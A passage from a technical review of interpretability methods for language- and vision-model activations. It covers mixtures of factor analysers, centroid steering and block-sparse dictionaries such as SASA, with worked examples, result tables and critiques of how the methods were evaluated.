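Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, or centroid. The columns of $W_k$ are its loadings, $z$ lists one factor value per loading, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal, so the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others, and all regions share it. Each region is thus a Gaussian cloud with covariance

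$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi,$$

long in the directions that the loadings span and thin in the rest. The number of loadings is the region's rank. The data determine only the subspace that the loadings span, since rotating the factors leaves $C_k$ unchanged.

If $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from region $k$, the mixture's density is $p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues start from random loadings and from centroids found by K-means, which groups points by their nearest centre. With random centroids, training took 38,880 steps instead of 28,008 and often reached a worse solution.

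There is no separate gate to train. For a new activation, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came from each region, called the region's responsibility:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}.$$

Within region $k$, the best estimate of the factor values is

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k),$$

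and the reconstruction is $\hat x = \sum_k r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$. When one region has nearly all the responsibility, only two terms matter, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the local offset $W_k \hat z_k$.

### Two regions in a plane

Suppose two equally common regions have centroids $(2, 2)$ and $(12, 2)$, each with one loading, and the noise has variance 1 in both coordinates. The first region's loading is $(3, 0)$, so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second region's loading is $(0, 3)$, which swaps the two variances.

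The point $(8, 3)$ is 6.1 from the first centroid and 4.1 from the second, so K-means would put it in the second region. The mixture divides each squared displacement by the region's variance in that direction. The sum is $6^2/10 + 1^2/1 = 4.6$ for the first region and $4^2/1 + 1^2/10 = 16.1$ for the second. The odds in favour of the first region are $e^{(16.1 - 4.6)/2}$, or about 314 to 1, so its responsibility is 99.7 per cent.

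In the first region, $\hat z = 3 \times 6 / (1 + 9) = 1.8$ and the local offset is $(5.4, 0)$. The centroid and the offset sum to $(7.4, 2)$, which leaves $(0.6, 1)$ unexplained. The horizontal offset is 5.4 rather than 6 because the model attributes a tenth of the horizontal displacement to noise.

Regions can have curved boundaries and may be disconnected. Along the horizontal line through both centroids, the second region extends from 9.6 to 16.6 and the first region covers the rest of the line. In Li and Sarwate's mixture, by contrast, the boundaries where the leading expert changes are flat.

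### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on residual-stream activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. Every region has rank 10, so the largest mixtures contain 352,000 vectors, counting one centroid and ten loadings per region.

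GPT-5-mini labelled 50 regions sampled from each mixture, using the 25 contexts most typical of each region. Narrow regions contain one token or a fixed pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts. Broad regions cover a theme, such as film genres. Narrow regions become more common as the number of regions grows. This shift is marked in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions are still broad when the mixture has 32,000 of them.

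The local directions often divide a region into subthemes. To see what a vector does, the researchers added it to an activation, or moved the activation towards it, and noted which next tokens became more likely. The centroid of the "National" region promotes words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One of the region's loadings promotes "League" and "Football", and another promotes "Commission" and "Congress". Variation is more often semantic (dependent on content) in broad regions and more often syntactic (dependent on form) in narrow ones. The labels for regions are reliable, since GPT-5-mini and three human annotators agreed perfectly on 29 of them. The labels for loadings are less reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.29 among the humans and 0.44 between the humans and GPT-5-mini.

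Regions with nearby centroids also tend to share a theme. One group in Llama contains separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues infer that a concept with a complicated shape may occupy several neighbouring regions, much as several atoms can tile a curve. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear without curvature, because a mixture with thousands of regions would also divide a large flat cloud of emotion words into neighbouring parts that share a theme.

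### How much of each decomposition is interpretable

An SAE assembles an activation from many atoms, and the mixture needs only a centroid and an offset. To compare the two, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and judged every part $v_i$ of each reconstruction as interpretable or not. The interpretable fraction is the total length of the interpretable parts divided by the total length of all parts:

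$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

It averages 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs. The difference is large, but the researchers judged the two methods by different procedures:

- For an SAE, a language model decided whether each active latent's description on Neuronpedia fitted the context. A poor description therefore counts against the latent, even if the latent itself is coherent.
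- For a local offset, human annotators looked at the ten activations with the most similar factor values in the region and the ten with the least similar. The offset passed if the near group shared a concept with the activation that was absent or much weaker in the far group.

The second test is probably easier to pass. It treats an offset of up to ten dimensions as one unit, whereas each of an SAE's latents has to pass on its own. Also, nearest neighbours in almost any reasonable representation will have something in common that the farthest points lack. One could apply the same test to SAEs by comparing activations whose lists of latents are most similar with those whose lists are least similar.

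Weighting by length also favours the mixture. Each centroid includes the average of all activations, which can be a long vector and is unrelated to the region's theme. An SAE usually stores this average in the decoder bias, which the formula leaves out. If a centroid has length 10, its offset has length 3, and only the centroid passes, the interpretable fraction is still 0.77. So the result supports the claim that most regions have a recognizable theme, but the ratio of 0.96 to 0.29 does not measure how much more interpretable the mixture is.

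### Finding causal variables

A second comparison uses two tasks from a public benchmark, MIB. In RAVEL, a method has to find the part of an activation that encodes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. In MCQA, it has to find the variable that points to the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For the mixtures and the SAEs, a supervised procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects which vectors to intervene on. DBM also serves as a baseline without either. DAS, the strongest supervised method, learns a subspace from labelled examples. Shafran and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

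| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
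| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE in every row. The researchers trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training prompts and made them much smaller than the ones described above, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. They reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs came from public collections trained on general text, so part of the mixture's advantage may come from training on the benchmark's prompts.

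Which method scores higher also depends on the layer. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, but on MCQA in Gemma, the mixture scores below the SAE at 15 of the first 17 layers and above it at all nine later layers.

When Shafran and colleagues restricted the masking procedure in Gemma to centroids, leaving out the offsets, accuracy on RAVEL barely changed (86, 64 and 59 per cent), but accuracy on MCQA fell from 80 to 39 per cent. They conclude that the region alone encodes the RAVEL attributes, while the position of the correct option depends on variation within regions.

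The other experiment complicates this conclusion for RAVEL. A single factor analyser, which has one centroid for all activations, matched the mixture's scores there, so its loadings must carry the information about continent, language and country. These attributes can appear as a choice among regions or as a position in one subspace, depending on the model one fits, so the RAVEL results do not show that activation space needs regions. MCQA provides better evidence for regions, because the single factor analyser reached only 35 per cent in both networks, against 80 and 71 per cent for the mixtures. Neither centroids alone nor a single subspace of the same rank was sufficient on this task. A single subspace of higher rank would be a useful further control.

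### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a place in activation space, and an SAE atom is a direction. To steer with a centroid, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way towards it,

$$x \mapsto (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha \mu_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

whereas they add a multiple of an SAE atom in the usual way. In the example above, moving $(8, 3)$ halfway to the first centroid gives $(5, 2.5)$. Part of the original activation disappears in the process, which adding an atom does not achieve.

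They steered continuations of "I think that" with 250 randomly chosen centroids or atoms per layer, trying 15 strengths for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Compared with SAEs, centroids roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. In most settings, centroids also beat the difference in means, a direction computed from examples with and without a concept. Larger mixtures did not steer consistently better.

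Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, did better than centroids. In Gemma, centroids matched both methods at expressing the concept but produced less fluent text. Their average fluency scores were 0.84 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.93 for ReFT-r1 and 1.01 for prompting.

The form of the intervention explains some of the advantage over SAEs. In a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma, centroids scored 0.24 on average when the researchers moved activations towards them, and 0.12 when they added them as directions. SAE atoms scored 0.18 as targets and 0.20 as directions, so centroids beat atoms only when used as targets. The descriptions may also matter, because the concept score compares the output with the description of the centroid or atom, and the SAE descriptions again came from Neuronpedia.

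Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, tested the same kind of mixture independently. They studied six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and weekdays, and asked whether points sampled from a method's representation of a concept steer a model towards the whole range of members. Their score, from 0 to 2, combines the two ratings above with diversity and with how well the output follows the original instruction. They trained mixtures with 9,000 regions on The Pile at several ranks and used the one region most associated with each concept. The first column averages over all six concepts, and the others are for weekdays alone:

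| Method | Gemma-3-1B, all concepts | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region of a mixture | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Factor analysis on concept data | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The mixture beats the SAE in most columns but fails on weekdays in Llama, perhaps because the weekdays there are spread across several regions and the test uses only one. A single factor analyser fitted to examples of the concept does better in every column, though it has the advantage of being given the relevant activations. On the three larger networks, prompting beats both the mixture and the SAE.

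Appapogu and colleagues also found that much of the advantage of such methods comes from having a centre. In Gemma-3-1B, sampling points in random directions around a concept's average activation scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixture, although this baseline did much worse in the other networks. For the SAE, they sampled from a subspace through the origin, so the latents had no centre. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the mixture finds better local directions than an SAE.

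### Reconstruction error

In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues compare reconstruction errors on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The SAEs are Gemma Scope's with 65K atoms and those of Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama. The figures are mean squared errors, not divided by the variance, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
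|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

They write that the SAEs have lower error in all settings, but their figures show two exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma, the mixture with 32,000 regions has slightly lower error than the SAE. At layer 8 of Llama, every mixture has much lower error than the SAE, but so does K-means, which only replaces each activation with the nearest centroid. That suggests a problem with this SAE or with how it was applied, so the row is weak evidence for the mixture. In the other two rows, the best mixture's error is 35 and 18 per cent higher than the SAE's.

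The mixture achieves these errors with only ten coordinates per activation, plus the choice of region, while typical Gemma Scope SAEs use tens or hundreds of active latents. But the mixture stores more vectors, up to 352,000. It also depends heavily on its training data. As Shafran and colleagues point out, it still assigns an activation unlike any in the training set to some region, even if none fits. An SAE is more flexible because it can combine learned atoms in new ways.

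At every layer, a mixture of 1,000 regions, with 11,000 vectors in all, does at least about as well as K-means with 32,000 centroids. Modelling variation within regions therefore takes fewer vectors than adding regions to reach similar performance. But with equal numbers of regions, the mixture's error is only about a quarter to a third lower than that of K-means. If activations varied in at most ten directions around each centroid, apart from slight noise, each region's ten loadings would remove most of the error. So the regions must have more than ten dimensions or contain a lot of noise. The first possibility fits the estimates of 15 to 26 dimensions that Zaher and colleagues report for layers of Gemma 2.

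### Learning the rank of each region

Every region in these mixtures has rank 10, which Shafran and colleagues describe as a conservative approximation to local dimension. Their results are evidence that different parts of activation space have different centres and directions of variation. Because the rank is fixed, the results do not test whether the parts also differ in dimension, as they can in a general stratified space. The region for "National" may well have fewer dimensions than the one for film genres, but both have ten loadings.

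The fitted mixtures could still be used to estimate a region's dimension, but only up to ten. If a region varies in only four directions, the other six loadings can shrink towards zero, and one could count those that remain clearly larger than the noise.

Statisticians have developed versions that learn the rank. *Adaptive Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Kaya and Salah, 2015) presents an algorithm that allows a different number of factors in each component. *Dynamic Mixture of Finite Mixtures of Factor Analysers with Automatic Inference* (2023) uses Bayesian methods to infer the number of clusters and the number of factors in each. Neither method appears to have been applied to language model activations in published work. Dalili and Mahdavi allow subspaces of different dimensions in language models, but they represent each activation as a sum of parts from different subspaces instead of assigning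 it to one subspace.

Finding unequal ranks in such a model would not by itself establish unequal dimensions, because rank depends on the size of a region as well as its dimension. For example, suppose points lie on a circle of radius 1, with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. Before noise is added, a region that covers 20 degrees of the circle has a standard deviation of 0.10 along the curve and 0.005 across it. The bend is small compared with the noise, so one factor is enough. A region that covers half the circle has standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.31 and needs two factors, although the curve is one-dimensional throughout. To support unequal dimensions, the ranks would have to stay different when the regions are of similar size, and as the number of regions increases.

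Differences in the amount of data and noise across regions could mislead in the same way. With 100 million activations and 32,000 regions, the average region has about 3,000 activations, but regions for common tokens have far more, and more data can support more factors. Because all regions share one noise matrix $\Psi$, a region with unusually strong noise would also need extra loadings to fit it. Convincing evidence would therefore include equal samples from each region, a separate noise level for each, and ranks that agree between training runs and with independent estimates of local dimension. The model should also predict held-out activations better than a fixed-rank mixture with the same total number of loadings, and give equal ranks on artificial data from a clustered manifold of constant dimension.

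Even then, a region's rank could reflect how many features are present together. As Fel and colleagues point out, a mixture represents a choice among subspaces, not a sum of them, so a single region's local directions may have to represent several features.

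## Block-sparse dictionaries, which add several subspaces

Suppose activations represent six independent concepts, each with ten possible values. A mixture that gives every combination its own region needs $10^6$ regions. A sum needs one atom per value, or 60 in total, with six active at a time. The sum can also represent combinations that never occurred in the training data, for which the mixture has no region.

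This count somewhat overstates how many regions a mixture needs, because each region has local directions. Ten values of one concept span at most nine dimensions around their average, so a single region of rank 54 could contain every combination of six concepts. But its loadings would describe one large subspace, without separating the directions of one concept from those of another. The problem gets worse when concepts can be absent. If any six of 100 concepts may be present, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets, before counting their values.

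Assigning each activation to one region suits mutually exclusive alternatives, such as which word a token is, especially if activations vary in different directions around each alternative. If features occur in many combinations and contribute the same vectors whatever else is present, a sum is a better fit. Text presumably contains both, since a token is only one word but its context has a topic, a tone and a language at once. Block-sparse dictionaries, like SAEs, model each activation as a sum, but each term is a point in a small subspace instead of a multiple of one atom.

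### Selecting blocks by their length

Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers. They divide the latents into blocks of equal size $b$ and reconstruct an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $S$ is the set of active blocks, $z_g$ lists the $b$ latents of block $g$, and the rows of $D_g$ are its atoms. Whether a block is active depends only on the length of $z_g$. If three blocks have latents (3, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1), their lengths are 5, 4 and 1.4. With a budget of two blocks, the first two pass through unchanged and the third becomes zero.

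Unlike the latents of most SAEs, these may be negative, so two atoms can cover a whole plane.

The three variants differ in how they compute the latents:

- The vanilla version has a linear encoder, which it learns separately from the decoder, and keeps the $k$ longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest blocks, but the atoms within a block have length one and are perpendicular. The encoder reuses them, so each latent is the dot product of the activation with an atom, times one learned scale for the whole model.
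- The group lasso version shortens every block by a threshold $\theta$ and sets blocks shorter than $\theta$ to zero. With $\theta = 2$, the three blocks above become (1.8, 2.4), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Its training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the block lengths.

### Why block sparsity fits a sum of subspaces

Fel and colleagues justify this design with a probabilistic argument. Suppose that each block is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. The latents of an active block are spread evenly over a ball of radius $R$, whose volume is $V_b$, and the activation contains Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An inactive block contributes $\log(1-p)$ to the log-probability of the code, and an active one contributes $\log p - \log V_b$. Combining these terms with the probability of the noise shows that the most probable code minimizes

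$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda\,|S|, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V_b\right).$$

The penalty counts active blocks, so a feature adds the same amount to the penalty wherever the activation lies within its subspace. A penalty on single latents counts a $b$-dimensional feature up to $b$ times, which encourages tiling.

The argument supports the form of the penalty more than its exact size, because $\lambda$ compares a probability with a density and so depends on the units of the latents. The argument also assumes that the dictionary is known and that the subspaces are flat. Latents spread evenly over a disc do not describe a circle, which leaves most of the disc empty. Fel and colleagues therefore have to assume that each manifold in the additive mixture lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Even with that assumption, finding the best set of blocks is computationally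 hard in general, and the encoders only approximate it.

### Sums of known features

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues generated activations from 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four features, with no noise added. The features' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, so the features are in superposition, unlike those in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark.

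For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution this block alone reconstructed:

| Model | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 |
| SMIXAE, as published | about 0.71 |
| SMIXAE, repaired | about 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analysers, as published | about 0.38 |
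| Mixture of factor analysers, repaired | about 0.88 |

Reconstruction from the true subspaces scores 0.99. The SAE also had signed latents, and it could use as many atoms for each feature as the feature's subspace has dimensions, so neither a sign constraint nor a limit on atoms per feature explains its low score.

The mixture of factor analysers fails because it averages the features' contributions instead of adding them. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). If two regions centred on the origin each cover one axis, each reconstructs at most its own part, and a weighted average of the two parts gives something like (0.5, 0.5). A weighted average of points in the two subspaces can equal the sum, since the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), so Fel and colleagues go too far in arguing that none could. However, the mixture's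 inference does not produce those points. A separate region for each set of four features would avoid the problem, but there are about 10.7 million such sets and only 300,000 training samples.

The repair for the mixture keeps its learned subspaces, selects the few that best fit an activation and solves for all their coordinates together. Fel and colleagues call this a heuristic, because it drops the model's assumption that each activation comes from one region. The repair for SMIXAE allows signed latents and selects the longest blocks separately for each activation instead of across a batch.

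The data were built as sums of small subspaces, so these scores measure how well each method recovers such sums. The best vanilla model also had four active blocks, the same as the number of features in each activation. Data in which each activation came from one region would presumably favour the mixture, so its failure here is not evidence that activations in real networks are sums. A harder test for block-sparse dictionaries would include features whose contributions depend on each other, or whose subspaces share directions.

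### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues then trained their models on activations from DINOv3, a vision model whose true features are unknown. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so the team could not use reconstruction error to choose the best block size. Instead, they estimated the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed precision. This total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their latents, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

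Blocks make the list shorter. Selecting 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, whereas selecting 48 of 12,288 separate atoms takes about 449. Larger blocks also leave less error to transmit, but they need more latents. When up to 20 per cent of the variance could remain unexplained, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla version, the best size was one to three dimensions, so single directions sometimes did as well as blocks. The minima are shallow, so Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the result more than any exact size.

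The comparison holds the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so a model with blocks of three has three times as many atoms and active latents as the SAE it is compared with. The description length accounts for the additions, but an SAE with as many of both as the block model might still do better than the one tested. A better test would compare the shortest description that each method achieves over all settings.

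The stable rank of a block measures how much of the block the model uses. It is 1 if the block's latents vary in a single direction and $b$ if they vary equally in all $b$ directions. Its average over blocks levels off at about three, even when blocks have 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models appear to be two- to four-dimensional.

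That range depends heavily on the measure. Stable rank compares the total variation with the strongest direction, so many weaker directions add little. The vanilla and Grassmannian blocks use roughly ten of their 16 dimensions by another measure, effective rank. A block may also contain several features, so its rank may not be the dimension of one concept. The results suggest that single directions are often too small a unit for DINOv3, but they don't give a reliable count of dimensions per concept.

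InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular angles, provides better evidence that a single block can represent a whole curved feature. Individual neurons and SAE atoms each respond to a narrow range of angles, but one Grassmannian block stayed active at every angle and represented the angle by position within the block. Fel and colleagues also found DINOv3 blocks that track lighting and shadow across different objects, and they used blocks to steer image generation.

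### Features that still split

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar synthetic test on the Grassmannian version, with 256 blocks of three dimensions and four active at a time. They compared it with an SAE of equal size, both with and without grouping its atoms after training:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
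| Raw SAE atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE atoms, best grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the SAE's atoms removes much of the block model's advantage over raw atoms, although more of it remains when features are correlated. The block model's own score is lower than the 0.93 to 0.97 above, possibly because Fel and colleagues reported the best of several settings.

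The main fault Jerpelea and Ananthram found is splitting, where one feature is spread over several blocks. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, some features needed two blocks to reach a recovery of 0.8, and others did not reach it with eight. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so no shape was impossible to capture. Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not help, and with eight active blocks every feature split.

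The splits differ from tiling because the two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of the same feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began responding to the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces became more alike for a while before moving apart. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, nothing in training favors removing either one. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the splits form.

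Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the model selects blocks. After a warm-up of about 16 epochs, the model goes through the blocks from longest to shortest for each activation until it has accepted $k$ of them. If a block's subspace overlaps an accepted block's subspace by more than 0.1, the model skips it and records a win for the accepted block. For example, if $k = 2$, the three longest blocks have lengths 5, 4 and 3, and only the first two overlap by more than 0.1, the model keeps the first and the third.

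Two blocks that share a feature can no longer divide an activation between them, so each has to learn the whole feature. Their overlap grows, and if it passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. A single threshold would not work well, because some blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features.

On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. But the thresholds suit synthetic features in random subspaces. If two related features in a real network share directions, the rule could prevent both from being active when both are present. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide the learning of blocks, and reports more coherent responses than three matched methods with 75 blocks per model.

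### A penalty on rank

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar model, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). It also keeps the longest blocks, but it adds a penalty intended to fit the dimension of each block to its feature. The encoder $E_k$ of block $k$ turns an activation $h$ into $r$ latents, and the decoder $D_k$ turns these latents back into a vector. Training minimizes

$$\text{mean}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*.$$

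The last term is the nuclear norm of $D_k E_k$, which is the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the block transmits one of its directions. The penalty can reduce small singular values to zero, so a block with room for $r$ dimensions may use fewer.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a recovery theorem for one feature that is spread evenly over a sphere in a subspace of dimension $d$. If only one block may be active, $r$ is at least $d$, and the penalty is positive but not too strong, every solution with the lowest possible loss assigns almost all activations to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem needs the penalty because, without it, two blocks that each span the subspace could divide the activations between them in any way and still reconstruct the feature perfectly.

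The theorem does not cover several features at once or show that training reaches the best solution. It also leaves out the kind of split that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed, in which two blocks cover perpendicular directions of one feature. Such a split causes a large error when only one block can be active, but when several can, both blocks can be active together. The nuclear norm then does little to prevent the split, because one block with two singular values of 1 has the same penalty as two blocks with one each. The split does, however, use one more of the limited number of active blocks.

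### Blocks of unequal size

Blocks of one size can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw three-dimensional blocks that contained up to three one-dimensional features. They therefore trained a model with 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three, and hoped that features would settle in blocks of the right size. Four attempts failed:

- When they selected blocks by length, the three-dimensional blocks were longer on average and won too often. Most segments ended up in them.
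- When they divided each length by the square root of the block's dimension, one-dimensional blocks won too often. A segment with a contribution of length 1 keeps its score of 1, but a sphere with a contribution of the same length scores only 0.58.
- Subtracting a penalty proportional to the dimension failed in a similar way.
- Replacing the fixed budget with JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active latents failed too.

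A model with blocks of mixed sizes would have reached a lower loss than one with equal blocks if its features had been in the right blocks. But features attach to blocks early in training, and gradient descent doesn't move them later because the loss would rise for a long time before falling.

SASA avoids some of this difficulty by starting every block with the same capacity. Selection therefore does not have to compare blocks of different nominal sizes, and a feature can stay in its block while the block's rank falls. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with synthetic features of one to eight dimensions and ten-dimensional blocks. They measured rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 90 per cent of the sum of their squares. The penalty lowered the average rank of blocks from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. Explained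 variance fell from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent.

The ranks move in the right direction, but four dimensions are still far too many for a one-dimensional feature, and the extra directions could carry parts of other features. A stronger penalty might remove them but increase the error. It would also affect rare features more than common ones, because in the loss above an error counts only when the feature is present, while the penalty always applies. If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of activations and has variance $v$ in some direction, a block that represents only this feature keeps the direction only if $pv > \lambda/2$. Two features of the same shape could therefore end up with different ranks because one is rarer. Neither method yet gives a reliable estimate of each feature's dimension.

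### Evidence from language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity in this form does not suit language, and suggest that hierarchical or temporal features may need other structures. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on language by training SASA on layer 7 of GPT2-Small, with 4,096 blocks of six dimensions and 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with three types of SAE that had the same number of atoms and an L0 of 120.

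Two of their measures concern absorption, in which the latents that normally signal a property stay weak or inactive because other latents represent it. A latent for words starting with "m" might be inactive on "Monday", for example, because a latent for Monday already covers the initial letter. The table gives percentages, with the best SAE chosen separately for each row:

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
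|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss recovered (higher is better) | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Mean absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3 | 21.7 |
| Mean absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| Identifying the member of a family (higher is better) | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions (higher is better) | 83.2 | 88.4 |

SASA is better on absorption and on identifying members, but it leaves about four times as much of the prediction loss unrecovered. Its advantage on first letters also depends on the settings, since at an L0 of 60 BatchTopK had slightly lower mean absorption (9.1 per cent against 10.7). The training also differed, because only SASA used normalized inputs and a learning-rate warm-up.

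The test on members measures, for example, whether the latents that detect weekdays also distinguish the individual days. SASA may use one block of six latents, and an SAE up to six separate latents. But a block or latent qualifies only if it is active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Tuesday would normally fail this condition, so the test excludes the latents that together cover the weekdays one day at a time. The result shows that one SASA block can signal both the family and the member, but not that an SAE lacks the information.

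Absorption for families has a related problem, because it is measured over a whole block for SASA but over a single latent for an SAE. A larger unit leaves fewer cases for other units to cover. With 12,288 atoms and an L0 of 120, reducing SASA's blocks from six dimensions to two raised absorption from 25.5 to 51.4 per cent, about the same as for the SAEs, and slightly improved reconstruction. A useful control would be to group an SAE's latents by co-activation and score each group as one unit.

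In Mistral-7B, SASA's first-letter absorption was 25.9 per cent, against 66.1 per cent for a published ReLU SAE. SASA also recovered slightly more of the prediction loss, with an L0 of 80 against the SAE's 285. But SASA and the SAE differ in training as well as in structure. Taking the block that best detects months and removing its directions from an activation cut the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent, while removing the weekday block's directions left it at 85 per cent. This is good evidence that Mistral-7B uses the month subspace, though the experiment did not include SAE latents for comparison.

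These models seem both to split one concept across several blocks and to merge several concepts into one block. Eight SASA blocks respond to month names in Mistral-7B, and two of them account for 67 per cent of the total length. This is more concentrated than the 77 SAE latents for months. In GPT2-Small, one block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different part of its subspace. These categories rarely apply to the same token, so they can share a block with little interference. The contribution of such a block is added to those of the other blocks, but within the block it falls in one of several alternative regions.

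## Which basis inside a multidimensional piece is the right one

A block of six latents represents a six-dimensional subspace, and the six numbers that locate a point in it depend on the choice of axes. A latent might track the day of the week under one set of axes and a mixture of day and month under another. Naming individual latents only makes sense if the data or the network determine which axes to use.

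### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis has this problem in its simplest form. The covariance within a region is $WW^\top + \Psi$, where the columns of $W$ are the loadings. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W Q Q^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so $W$ and $WQ$ fit all data equally well. Take the loadings (2, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & -1.41 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

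The new loadings are (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The old and new loadings both give a horizontal variance of 4, a vertical variance of 1 and no correlation. If the horizontal axis stood for a film's genre and the vertical axis for its age, each new loading would mix the two.

A researcher can choose a basis by convention, such as taking the longest axis of the cloud first. This makes the choice reproducible, but the longest axis depends on how strongly the network scales each feature, and a round cloud has no longest axis.

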